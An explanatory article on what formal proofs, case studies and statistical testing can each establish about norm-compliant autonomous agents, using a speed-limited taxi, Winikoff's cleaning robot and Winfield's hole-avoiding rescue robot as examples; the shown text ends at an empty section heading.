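# Formal verification and case-study evaluation of norm-compliant autonomous agents: what each can and cannot establish

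## What a proof and a case study each claim

An autonomous agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Examples include cleaning robots, driverless cars and assistants built on language models. A norm-compliant agent is one designed to follow rules as it works, such as traffic law, a hospital's privacy policy or a ban on entering certain rooms. Evidence that it follows them comes mainly from formal verification and case studies. In formal verification, engineers use mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that a program, or a simplified description of the agent, meets a precisely stated requirement. In a case study, researchers put the agent in one or a few chosen scenarios, simulated or real, and report what it did.

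An engineer can prove that a driverless taxi never exceeds 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, but the proof is about a model, which is a simplified description of the taxi and its streets. It covers every run, meaning every course of events the model allows, and there may be infinitely many. A tester who has sent the real taxi round a route can claim only that it kept to the limit on those drives. Neither claim implies the other, and they can both be true of a taxi that speeds tomorrow, because a speed limit sign hidden behind a hedge may be missing from both the model and the test route.

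### What it means to keep a norm

A norm is a rule about what an agent must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission) in a given situation. An agent can break a norm but not a hard constraint, according to *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A limiter that cuts a taxi's engine at 50 km/h is a hard constraint, while the legal speed limit is a norm because the taxi can exceed it, though someone may then have to pay a fine.

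Norms also have exceptions. Slavkovik and colleagues describe two cases of a driverless taxi speeding in a 50 km/h zone. In one, the road is empty and dry and the taxi speeds to arrive sooner. In the other, the passenger is having a medical emergency. They class the first as disobedience and the second as a justified exception that should carry no fine. The speed record could be identical in both cases. An evaluator who counts every reading above 50 as a violation therefore assumes that the rule has no exceptions, as does an engineer who writes "never above 50" into a specification.

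Turning the norm into a constraint would not remove the difficulty. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that constraints can fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments, and that responsible conduct sometimes requires disobedience. Their example is a robot guide dog that refuses a command to cross on a green light because a car is running the red. Their argument is conceptual, and they built no system because they thought a toy implementation would have taught them little more.

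Before applying a norm, someone has to decide how to classify the facts. A counts-as rule links a plain fact to a legal or social concept. For example, a disc with a red rim and the number 50 counts as a speed limit. Such rules can be contentious. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a social media platform where images of female nipples count as explicit content, so the rule also covers videos that teach breast self-examination. Whoever encodes a norm for an agent has to encode its counts-as rules too, and a mistake in those rules changes which conduct the norm covers, even though the norm's wording stays the same.

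Compliance can be weak or strong. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a robot in a care facility. The patient's family wants it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the physician wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. Then the family walks in just as the physician makes her request. Weak compliance allows an agent to abort rather than violate a norm, so the robot complies if it halts, because every step it took respected the norms. From the family's and the physician's point of view, however, it has broken both rules. Strong compliance requires the norms to hold at every step of an unending run, so an agent cannot achieve it by shutting down.

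Not every agent can comply strongly with every set of norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent complies strongly exactly when none of its runs reaches a state of conflict. They identify three sources of conflict. The norms may require an action that the agent cannot perform, an action that another norm forbids, or two different actions at once, as in the care facility. Their agents consider only the current state, which saves computation but means that an agent can reach a conflict that it might have avoided by planning ahead.

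They also identify "safe" norms, with which any agent in their framework complies strongly. Rules that only forbid actions are safe because the agent can always wait. Obligations are safe if the agent can perform the required action whenever the rule applies and no two obligations ever apply together. But a taxi that never leaves the depot obeys every speed limit, so proof that an agent obeys a list of prohibitions is useful only alongside some evidence that it does its job.

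### How a proof proceeds

Verification starts from a system model, a simplified description of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the taxi's model includes only the speed-limit zone (50 or 80 km/h) and the taxi's speed, in steps of 10 from 0 to 80 km/h. That makes 2 × 9 = 18 possible states. At each time step, the controller moves the speed by at most 10 km/h towards the current zone's limit, and the zone may change.

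The engineer then needs a specification, a precise statement of the property that the system should have. The usual language for it is temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators for how things unfold along a run: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ○ for "at the next step". The speed rule becomes

□(zone50 → speed ≤ 50)

which means that at every moment of the run, if the taxi is in a 50 zone, its speed is at most 50. A demand for progress, to rule out the taxi that stays in the depot, could be □(booked → ◇arrived): whenever a passenger has booked, the taxi sooner or later arrives.

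Once the engineer has a model and a specification, she can run a model checker, which automatically searches every state the model can reach. In this case it finds a run that breaks the speed rule. The taxi is doing 80 in an 80 zone, the zone changes to 50, and the taxi needs three steps to slow down. Such a run is called a counterexample, and it is often the most useful product of verification because the engineer can see from it where the design went wrong. Suppose she adds a map that gives three steps' warning of every lower limit, and has the controller brake on the warning. The speed now goes 80, 70, 60, 50, and the taxi crosses the boundary legally. A second search finds no counterexample. Because it covered every reachable state, the result holds for all runs of the model, however long.

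The proof holds only where the model matches the world. The three steps' warning is an assumption the engineer wrote into the model, and searching that model cannot test it. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap", and says the operating environment is arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying these systems.

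A more detailed model narrows the gap but has more states to check. Adding ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road is wet or a passenger is aboard, would raise the taxi's 18 states to as many as 18,432. This growth, known as state-space explosion, is the main practical limit on model checking. Theorem proving avoids it. A person and a program construct a logical proof together, and the proof can cover infinitely many states. Luckcuck cites work by Mitsch and colleagues, who proved that a ground rover keeps its distance from fixed and moving obstacles. The prover carried out 85% of the steps automatically, and the rest needed a human expert.

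Engineers can also check the agent's program directly. Luckcuck's example is a pilotless aircraft whose decisions Webster and colleagues checked against the United Kingdom's Rules of the Air. A tool could inspect the aircraft's choices because its controller was a BDI agent, which is programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Luckcuck says such checks assume correct sensors. For the taxi, the theorem would be that the agent never chooses to exceed 50 while it believes it is in a 50 zone. The theorem would still be true if the camera misread the sign and the taxi broke the speed limit as a result.

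One remedy Luckcuck describes is to keep checking while the agent operates. Engineers verify a model of a car and its surroundings in advance, and an onboard monitor compares the actual surroundings with that model. If they differ, for example because another vehicle is closer than the model allows, the car makes a safe stop. For many rules, such a stop achieves compliance only in the weak sense, as with the robot that halts between family and physician.

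Verifiers do not always have access to the agents. *Formal Frameworks for Verifying Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2016) deals with systems in which strangers' agents take part, so that nobody can assume that they know the norms, let alone obey them. One of its two proposals is to analyse the system under different types of compliance, which makes any guarantee conditional on how the participants behave. (Whether anyone can prove a program correct at all, as opposed to a model of it, is an older dispute.)

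Verification, the subject so far, checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification was the right one. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification asks "Am I building the product right?" and validation asks "Am I building the right product?" The formula □(zone50 → speed ≤ 50) has no exception for the dying passenger, so a perfect proof of it would guarantee that the taxi never speeds to the hospital. Whether that is a defect depends on the law and on what people want from taxis, and more computing power will not settle it. Trials can help, because a person who watches the taxi keep to the speed limit with a patient inside may notice what the formula is missing.

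### What a few cases can support

Software engineers use the term "case study" loosely. In *Case Study Research in Software Engineering*, Wohlin (2021) examined the 100 most recent articles from seven journals that used the label and found that 47 were mislabelled, most of them because they lacked a real-life context. His definition requires a present-day phenomenon in its real setting, several methods of data collection, and investigators who take no active part in the case. He classified the articles alone, so another reader might classify some differently, but his list is public, and *Insights Towards Better Case Study Reporting in Software Engineering* (2024) cites later work by Wohlin and Rainer that found a similar proportion. Wohlin thinks a small laboratory evaluation should be called an evaluation or an illustration, and many trials of norm-compliant agents are of this kind. The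 looser usage is too common to avoid, but it can lead readers to give a simulated demonstration as much weight as fieldwork.

Under either usage, a single case can refute a general claim. One drive at 63 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, with no emergency to excuse it, disproves the claim that the taxi never speeds. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, illustrates this with Karl Popper's example of a single black swan disproving the claim that all swans are white. Drives without speeding cannot prove that the taxi never speeds. If there were a proof that the taxi never speeds, the 63 km/h drive would not make the proof invalid, but it would show that the model differs from the world somewhere, perhaps because the map had a boundary in the wrong place.

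A case can also show that something is possible. One successful drive through a town establishes that the design works at least once, which tells us something useful about a new technique but very little about an established one. A case can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to specify. According to Flyvbjerg, researchers who do in-depth case studies typically report that the material forced them to give up some of their preconceptions. He has fieldwork in mind, where the people under study can challenge the researcher's views. A simulation can only produce surprises that its programming allows. Even so, crude simulations are more useful than one might expect. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulator could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field test, although reproducing a known bug is easier than finding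 it.

Generalising from a case study requires further argument. *Empirical Formal Methods* (ter Beek and Ferrari, 2022) describes case studies as highly realistic, but with results specific to the setting studied. The methodologist Robert Yin, whom the evaluation website BetterEvaluation quotes, answers that case studies are "generalizable to theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes". In this analytic generalisation, the investigator first shows how the findings bear on a theory, then uses the theory to identify other situations where the same thing should happen. For the taxi, the theory might be that it speeds because it reacts to a new limit only after passing the sign. If so, it should speed wherever the limit drops sharply and comply where the limit rises. The inference is stronger if the investigator stated the theory beforehand, considered rival explanations (a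 faulty speedometer, say) and found the same pattern in further cases. Such an inference gives a reason to expect a certain kind of failure under certain conditions, but not an estimate of how often it will occur.

The choice of case also matters. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It picked a workplace that followed every safety regulation, rather than sampling workplaces at random. If damage appeared there, it was likely to appear in more careless workplaces too. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. The corresponding test for the taxi would use the hardest stretch of road anyone can find, with heavy rain, a half-hidden sign and a steep drop in the speed limit, in the hope that a taxi that copes there will also cope on easier roads.

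That hope is weaker for software than for solvents. The clinic's reasoning works because more exposure plausibly does more harm. Software need not follow that pattern. A taxi may manage the rainstorm because it slows down in rain, then miss a faded sign in sunshine. Luckcuck mentions that engineers have to check whether a neural network could classify two images differently when they look the same to a human. Where that can happen, how hard a situation is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for the machine. Flyvbjerg also admits that no method identifies critical cases with certainty. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg as a critical case for a study of urban planning, but discovered halfway through that its business lobby was unusually powerful, which made it an extreme case instead.

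### From clean runs to a failure rate

Statistical testing lies between proof and case study. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) distinguishes verification, which aims to determine whether the set of failing inputs is empty, from reliability estimation, which estimates how much of actual use falls inside that set. A counterexample shows that the set is not empty but leaves its size unknown.

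Suppose that the taxi makes n test trips and keeps the speed limit on all of them. Let p be the probability that it breaks the limit on a trip. If the trips are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a record very unlikely, so the upper limit for p is the value at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

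p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the method, which would set the limit too low at most one time in twenty over many series of n trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication.

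For n = 100 the bound is 3%, or 2.95% without the approximation. A taxi that speeds on 1% of trips still has a 37% chance of completing all 100 without a violation (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A single violation in the 100 trips would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

The derivation assumes that the trips are independent, that p stays the same throughout, and that the trips are a random sample from the conditions in which people will use the taxi. Each assumption fails easily. A hundred repetitions of the same trip by a deterministic program in an unchanging simulator amount to one observation. If the program behaves randomly, repetitions give more information, but only about that trip. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that average success rates hide this difference. An agent that always fails on half of its tasks and one that fails on every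 task half the time both score 50%. They propose a consistency measure that averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0, and the user of the first can learn which tasks to avoid. The 3/n bound also ignores severity, since a trip at 52 km/h and a trip at 110 km/h each count as one failure.

A constant p is doubtful for any system that its makers keep changing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, name software updates and shifting environments as reasons the standard models may not hold for driverless cars, although they think the models can still be useful approximations. Strictly, an update to the taxi's controller restarts the count unless someone can show that the change does not affect speeding behaviour.

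Most case studies deliberately break the assumption that scenarios are sampled from the conditions of use, because testers pick difficult scenarios to find faults. Zhao and colleagues call this directed testing and contrast it with operational testing, where the tests follow the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations in actual use. A hundred runs without a failure in hand-picked scenarios do not bound the failure rate at 3%, because the scenarios were not sampled from the distribution that the rate refers to. These runs can contribute to an estimate if the testers also know how often each kind of scenario occurs in actual use and weight the results accordingly.

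Directed testers tend to report coverage instead, the share of relevant situations or requirements that their tests exercised. If the taxi's testers list five kinds of weather by day and by night and run all ten combinations, coverage of that list is 100%. But someone had to choose those five kinds, and Zhao and colleagues object that such divisions of continuous conditions are arbitrary and that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester could find and fix many of those without making the system noticeably safer. Still, their own models do not always favour driving ordinary miles over directed testing, or the reverse.

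Sampling alone is impractical for rare and serious failures. Ray and Thakkar calculate that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion runs without a failure. A partial proof can reduce that number. Suppose a proof rules out failure everywhere except in a region that accounts for a share w of actual use. Testers then need to sample only inside that region, and the number of clean runs required falls from 3/τ to 3w/τ, where τ is the target rate. For a target of one in a billion, three million runs are enough if the unproved region accounts for a thousandth of use, and three thousand are enough if it accounts for a millionth. If the taxi's engineers had proved compliance for 90% of its trips, a hundred clean trips drawn at random from the other 10% would bound the overall failure rate at 0.3% instead of 3%.

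The calculation requires an exactly known distribution of use, as Ray and Thakkar acknowledge, and a proof about the program that will actually run. Their tool works on deterministic programs with whole-number inputs, but it reached an exact answer for only 59 of 126 benchmark programs and gave an interval for the rest. For a taxi, the proof would probably be about a model instead. The 90% of trips it covers would then be free of speeding only if the map gives its three steps' warning on all of them. Checking that means sampling those trips too.

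## A cleaning robot proved correct and then tested

The taxi's proof depended on an assumption about its map, which the engineer had written down. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) gives an example of a proof that depended on an unstated assumption. Winikoff proved that a simulated robot always finishes cleaning its grid, then ran the program and found five kinds of error. The robot has one obligation, to clean up, and no prohibitions, so it is about as simple as an agent with a duty can be.

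### The robot and the proof

Each square of the grid holds a whole number of units of rubbish. Some squares have bins, and the robot knows which. It keeps a record of how much rubbish each square holds, with a blank for any square it has not yet sensed. At each step it follows the first of these plans that applies:

1. If the record for its own square is blank, it senses how much rubbish is there.
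2. If it is carrying nothing and the record shows every square clean, it stops.
3. If it is carrying nothing and its own square is clean, it moves to a square with recorded rubbish or, failing that, to a blank one.
4. If it is carrying nothing and the record shows rubbish on its own square, it picks up as much as it can carry.
5. If it is carrying rubbish and is not at a bin, it moves to a bin.
6. If it is carrying rubbish and is at a bin, it drops the rubbish.

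The goal is a robot that carries nothing and whose record shows zero for every square. To prove that the robot always gets there, Winikoff defined a quantity M that measures the work left:

M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

Here h is the number of units the robot is carrying, and the sum runs over all squares ℓ. For a square the robot has sensed, w is the recorded amount. For a blank square, w is N + 1, where N is the most rubbish any square holds. A known unit of rubbish counts 1 on the floor, ½ in the robot's grip and 0 in a bin, and M is zero exactly when the robot has reached its goal.

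Sensing lowers M because it replaces N + 1 with a number no larger than N. Picking up a unit lowers M by ½, and dropping it lowers M by another ½. Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row, because every move takes it to a square where it next senses, picks up or drops. M therefore keeps falling by at least ½ at a time until it reaches zero.

For example, suppose a grid has two squares, A and B, with two units of rubbish at A and a bin but no rubbish at B. The robot starts at A with a blank record and can carry one unit at a time. With N = 2, M starts at 3 + 3 = 6. The robot senses two units at A (M = 5) and picks one up (M = 4.5). It moves to B, senses that B is clean (M = 1.5) and drops its load (M = 1). Then it returns to A, picks up the second unit (M = 0.5) and drops it at B (M = 0).

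The same argument works for a grid of any size with any amount of rubbish. Winikoff wrote it in ordinary mathematical prose, which he thought was more common in practice than a formal proof that a computer can check.

### What the proof left out

One unstated assumption is that the grid has at least one bin. Without one, plan 5 has no square to choose, and the robot fails as soon as it picks something up.

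The proof also depends on the record matching the grid, which is used to show that picking up rubbish lowers M. When the robot picks up rubbish, the program subtracts the amount actually on the square from the record. If the record shows rubbish that is not there, the program subtracts zero and M does not fall.

Suppose the record shows one unit on a square that is in fact clean. The robot arrives carrying nothing, and plan 4 applies. It picks up zero units, so it is still carrying nothing and the record still shows one unit. Plan 4 applies again, with the same result, and so on for ever. Plan 1 could correct the record, but it applies only to blank squares. (Winikoff's program included a check that detected this loop and aborted the run.)

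The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the record shows zero for a square that has rubbish on it, the robot never goes there to clean. It stops with the rubbish still on the floor, yet it has met its goal as Winikoff wrote it, because that goal refers to the record. The fault is in the specification, which should have required the squares themselves to be clean.

A record can also be too low without being zero. If a square holds three units, the record shows one, and the robot can carry three, the robot picks up all three and the record falls to −2. None of the plans handles negative amounts, so the robot eventually halts with an error. But if the record falls to −1, the robot recovers by luck, because the program used −1 as its code for a blank, so the robot senses the square again.

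Such false records would be common outside a simulation. A sensor can misread, a grip can slip, another robot can clean a square first, and people drop litter. Winikoff asks readers whether they spotted all of the assumptions, then lists them. The others include that nothing ever blocks the robot's path and that the robot never breaks down.

Experts have missed such assumptions too. Winikoff takes an example from the software engineer Daniel Jackson about binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The usual program finds the middle of the range by adding the lowest and highest positions and dividing by two. Jon Bentley and others had proved this method correct, and a generation of programmers relied on it. Then Joshua Bloch, who had written a version for the Java library, found that it could fail on very long lists. Java's standard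 integers stop at 2,147,483,647, so adding positions 1.2 billion and 1.4 billion gives a negative number. Bentley and the others had treated integers as unlimited in their proof, which did no harm while computer memories were too small to hold such a list.

### Trying every start

Winikoff then ran the program from every starting configuration of a 2 by 2 grid within set limits. Each square held zero to three units, and its record was blank or showed zero to three. The robot could carry one to four units, started with any load it could carry, and started on any square. There were one to four bins. The total was 5⁴ × 4⁴ × 14 × 4 × 4 = 35,840,000 configurations, where 14 is the number of combinations of capacity and load. Running them all took just under 44 minutes and produced four kinds of error: stopping too early, the endless loop, the lucky recovery and the halt with no plan to follow.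 Separate runs without bins produced the fifth kind.

Tests from a hundred random starts found only the early stop and the loop. The halt requires a square with three units, a record of one and a robot that can carry at least three, which rarely occur together by chance. Tests from a thousand random starts took less than half a second and found all four kinds of error that could occur in them. The missing-bin error could not occur because every random start included a bin.

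These tests exposed the false-record problem only because Winikoff gave each square's record a 10% chance of starting as a random number instead of a blank. If every record had started blank, as it naturally would on a new robot, all thousand runs would have passed, because nothing in his simulation can make a correct record false. A tester can therefore overlook the same situations as someone writing a proof.

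Testing every starting configuration soon becomes impractical as the grid grows. Within the same limits, a 3 by 3 grid has about 580 trillion starting configurations, and testing them all at the speed of the original runs would take more than 1,300 years.

Winikoff therefore proposes linking tests to proofs by a series of comparisons, each of which changes only one thing. If the results differ, the cause must be the thing that changed. He made three such comparisons for the robot:

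- He compared random tests with the full set of starts, using the same program. This showed that a hundred tests were too few and suggested that a thousand were enough.
- He compared the program with a second version that followed the robot's formal description directly, trying every start in both. The same situations caused trouble, but the second version reported an error as soon as a record went negative, which exposed the program's double use of −1.
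- He compared the second version with the proof. Once he required bins and blank records, about 3.3 million starts on a 2 by 4 grid produced no errors, in agreement with the corrected proof.

The method assumes that most errors show up in small cases. Winikoff cites experiments that support this assumption, but every comparison except the one with the proof would miss a fault that appears only on large grids. He says the results give "some confidence" but does not say how much. He had tried the method only on this toy program, though other researchers later combined proof, simulation and trials on a physical robot.

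### Why testing cannot replace the proof

The cleaning robot is a very small BDI agent, and larger ones have far too many possible runs to test them all. A BDI agent typically has several plans for each goal, and when one fails it tries another. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of an agent that has to get home, which may walk to the station, find that the trains are late, and then cycle or take a bus. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths through such programs, where a path is one complete sequence of actions, including any that fail.

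Suppose that a goal has two plans, and that each plan can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways. The agent can achieve the goal with the first plan it tries, or fail with that plan and succeed with the other. Since it can start with either plan, the number of successful paths is

2s + 2fs.

The second term makes the total grow very quickly. If each higher-level plan has two sub-goals, a program with one level of goals has 4 successful paths, one with two levels has 1,024, and one with three levels has about 6.33 trillion. Without second attempts, the numbers would be 2, 8 and 128. The three-level program contains only 62 actions, but trying every successful path at a thousand tests a second would take 200 years. There are also about 18 trillion unsuccessful paths.

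Removing the second attempts would make these agents easier to test but less robust. Winikoff and Cranefield consider an agent with three levels of goals, three plans for each goal and actions that fail 5% of the time. They calculate that its top-level goal fails 0.8% of the time with further attempts and 72% without them.

These counts are for idealised programs, but those for a real program are similarly large. Winikoff and Cranefield estimated that a workflow system at the carmaker Daimler, with 57 goals, has between about a trillion and 300 billion billion successful paths, depending on how many actions each plan contains.

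Testing every path is a very demanding standard, however. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) calculated how many tests would exercise every branch of the same programs at least once. For the 62-action program, 141 tests are enough, and the most demanding of his four examples needs 10,777. Programmers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum, and it is especially weak for agents, whose later behaviour can depend on what they tried earlier. Even covering every path would not guarantee finding an error like the robot's −2, because a path includes the actions the agent took but not the numbers involved.

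There are too many paths to test them all, but testers can still estimate a failure rate. After n trials without a failure, the 3/n bound is the same whether a program has 128 paths or 6 trillion, provided the trials are a random sample of actual use.

Another advantage of proofs is that they can be combined. Suppose the cleaning robot runs on fuel, and engineers test separately whether it can fetch rubbish and whether it can return to a bin. If they always tested the return with a full tank, they have learned little about returning after a long fetch. They could instead prove that every fetch leaves at least five units of fuel and that the robot can always return with five units. Together, the two proofs establish that it can complete the whole trip.

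### What "eventually clean" leaves out

A natural specification for the robot is ◇clean, meaning that the grid is sooner or later clean. Winikoff argues that it can demand too much and too little. It demands too much if a wall blocks off part of the grid or the robot cannot carry enough fuel to reach a far corner. No robot could succeed there, so nobody could prove that this one does. His alternative requires success only where success is possible:

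(I ∧ ∃A ∈ 𝒜\*. [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

I stands for the assumptions about the starting situation, G for the goal and P for the robot's program. 𝒜\* is the set of all sequences of actions available to the robot, and [A]G means that G must hold after the robot carries out sequence A. The formula means that if the starting assumptions hold and some sequence of actions would achieve the goal, then the program achieves it.

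Winikoff points out that this is still too demanding. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one, some action wins the prize, so the formula requires the agent to win even though it cannot know which door to choose. A better definition of "possible" would have to account for what the agent can know, but Winikoff does not work one out.

"Eventually" is also too weak a requirement, because a robot that takes a century to clean a room satisfies it. Winikoff suggests requiring the robot to finish within some multiple of the best possible solution, which means working out that solution for each grid. He also measured how far the robot travelled on a 2 by 2 grid, from all 57,344 starts with at least one bin and a blank record. The average distance was 6.18 squares and the maximum was 26, which only four starts produced. A thousand random starts would have had about a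 7% chance of including at least one of those four.

The proof also implies a deadline, though Winikoff does not derive it. On these grids M starts at 18 or less, and every action except a move lowers it by at least ½, so there can be at most 36 such actions. Since one of them follows every move, there can be at most 36 moves. A move covers at most two squares, so the total distance is at most 72. This limit is much looser than 26, but the same reasoning gives a limit for a grid of any size.

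### The dispute over program proofs

Proofs of programs are nearly as old as electronic computers. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948. Around 1970 Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of such proofs, argued that testing can show a program has bugs but never that it has none. The number of paths through a BDI program illustrates his point.

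De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that proofs would not give programmers the confidence they wanted. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, restate it and use the result. Even then errors can survive for years, and one published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. A program's verification may run to thousands of tedious lines that nobody will read. They also denied that the verification of a large system could be the sum of many small ones, because real software is full of patches and special cases, and changing a single line can break it. That contradicts Winikoff's argument that proofs combine. Proofs do combine if each part of a system leaves the conditions that the next one needs, but in an untidy system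 those conditions may be hard to state.

The robot example is evidence against part of their argument. Winikoff's proof was short and readable, the kind they trusted, but its assumptions were still easy to miss. A proof checker would have rejected the pick-up step, because nothing in the robot's description guarantees that recorded rubbish is really there. The example also supports their observation that the step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal. Winikoff wrote the goal in terms of the rubbish recorded instead of the rubbish on the floor, and a proof checker would not have caught this.

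Practitioners were divided. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a developer with ten years' experience of statistical software could not recall a case where a proof would have been useful, and listed faulty specifications alongside ordinary bugs as a main source of error. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote a critical *Letter to the Editor* for the same issue. He later complained that De Millo and colleagues had contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

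Winikoff cites a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie of about 1,100 accidental deaths involving computers up to 1992. More than 90% resulted from faulty interaction between people and computers, and no more than 3%, or 30 deaths, from software bugs. Winikoff concludes that specifications should cover the people around a system as well as its code. But one failure of a Patriot missile battery caused 28 of the 30 deaths, so a single accident more or less would have changed the percentage a great deal. The figures are also old, and an agent that works without an operator may fail in different ways.

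The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification*. He argued that deduction can verify an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not a program running on a physical machine. In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he was attacking a claim to absolute certainty that verifiers did not make. They pointed to existing work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims, and that proofs can be conclusive about abstract structures but not about physical systems.

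Later critics have mostly disputed how much follows from this. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, notes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that the proof takes one line if the specification is always true. That refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but a user learns nothing from such a specification about what the machine will do. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

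Fetzer's distinction does not explain what went wrong with the cleaning robot. All its failures happened in simulation, on a computer that executed the program correctly, and they came from missing premises and a badly chosen goal. The binary-search error is closer to what he had in mind, because the machine's integers differed from those in the proof. But once programmers knew about the difference, they could model it and prove a corrected program for integers of limited size. They can do the same for any other difference they know about, though Fetzer is right that deduction alone cannot show that they have found every difference.

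## A robot that keeps people from falling into a hole

The cleaning robot existed only as a program, so nobody could compare the proof about it with a physical robot's behavior. That comparison is possible for a small wheeled robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, whose duty is also harder than tidying because it must prevent harm it did not cause. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes trials of this robot in an arena where other robots stood in for people. A year later, Winfield and two computer scientists from Liverpool verified a rebuilt version of its decision-making. The trials and the verification produced very different failure rates.

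### Choosing by simulated consequences

The part of the robot that makes these decisions is called a consequence engine. It simulates each action the robot could take next, along with what the people nearby will probably do in the meantime, and gives each outcome a danger score. In the example Winfield and colleagues use, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole. A robot and a person are both heading for the hole, and the robot has four possible actions:

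| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the lowest score for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. A robot forbidden to collide with people would have stood still and let her fall. Winfield and colleagues note that this resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. They do not think this makes the robot ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

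The real version involved more actions. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The stand-ins for people could not sense the hole and drove straight towards it, but they steered away from anything that came close, so the robot could save one by getting in its way. A camera system tracked everyone's position, and a laptop ran the engine twice a second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second cycle, enough to follow 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Each action consisted of driving to one of 30 points around the hole and the robot's goal. The program scored each action by a weighted sum of how close it brought the robot to its goal and how much danger it left everyone in.

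### One person, then two

Alone in the arena, the robot avoided the hole on every run. When there was one stand-in for a person, the robot intercepted it every time and then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report only "a number of experiments" of this kind, and without the exact number, the 3/n rule cannot give a bound on the failure rate.

They then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The robot saved both stand-ins in 3 runs, only one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in 58% of runs.

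The robot had time to save one stand-in, but videos of the failures showed it setting off towards one, detecting the danger to the other, changing course and reaching neither. The engine started afresh every half second with no memory of a rescue already under way, so a slight change in its predictions could reverse its choice. The successful rescues happened because small differences in starting position or timing led the robot to detect one danger before the other.

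A tie-breaking rule would probably have prevented many of these failures. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left one out, on the grounds that ethicists should decide whom a robot saves. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one person over another, but it does not justify saving nobody. The robot could have picked one person at random and stuck to the choice without favouring either. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov's later robots do this.

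Winfield used directed testing, deliberately setting up a balanced dilemma, so the 58% doesn't estimate how the robot would do in ordinary use. The figure is rough even for this one arrangement, because if the 33 runs were independent, the true chance of saving nobody could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. The stand-ins in the trials always swerved away from an approaching robot, while a person might stop, step the wrong way or push past it.

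### Rebuilding the engine for a model checker

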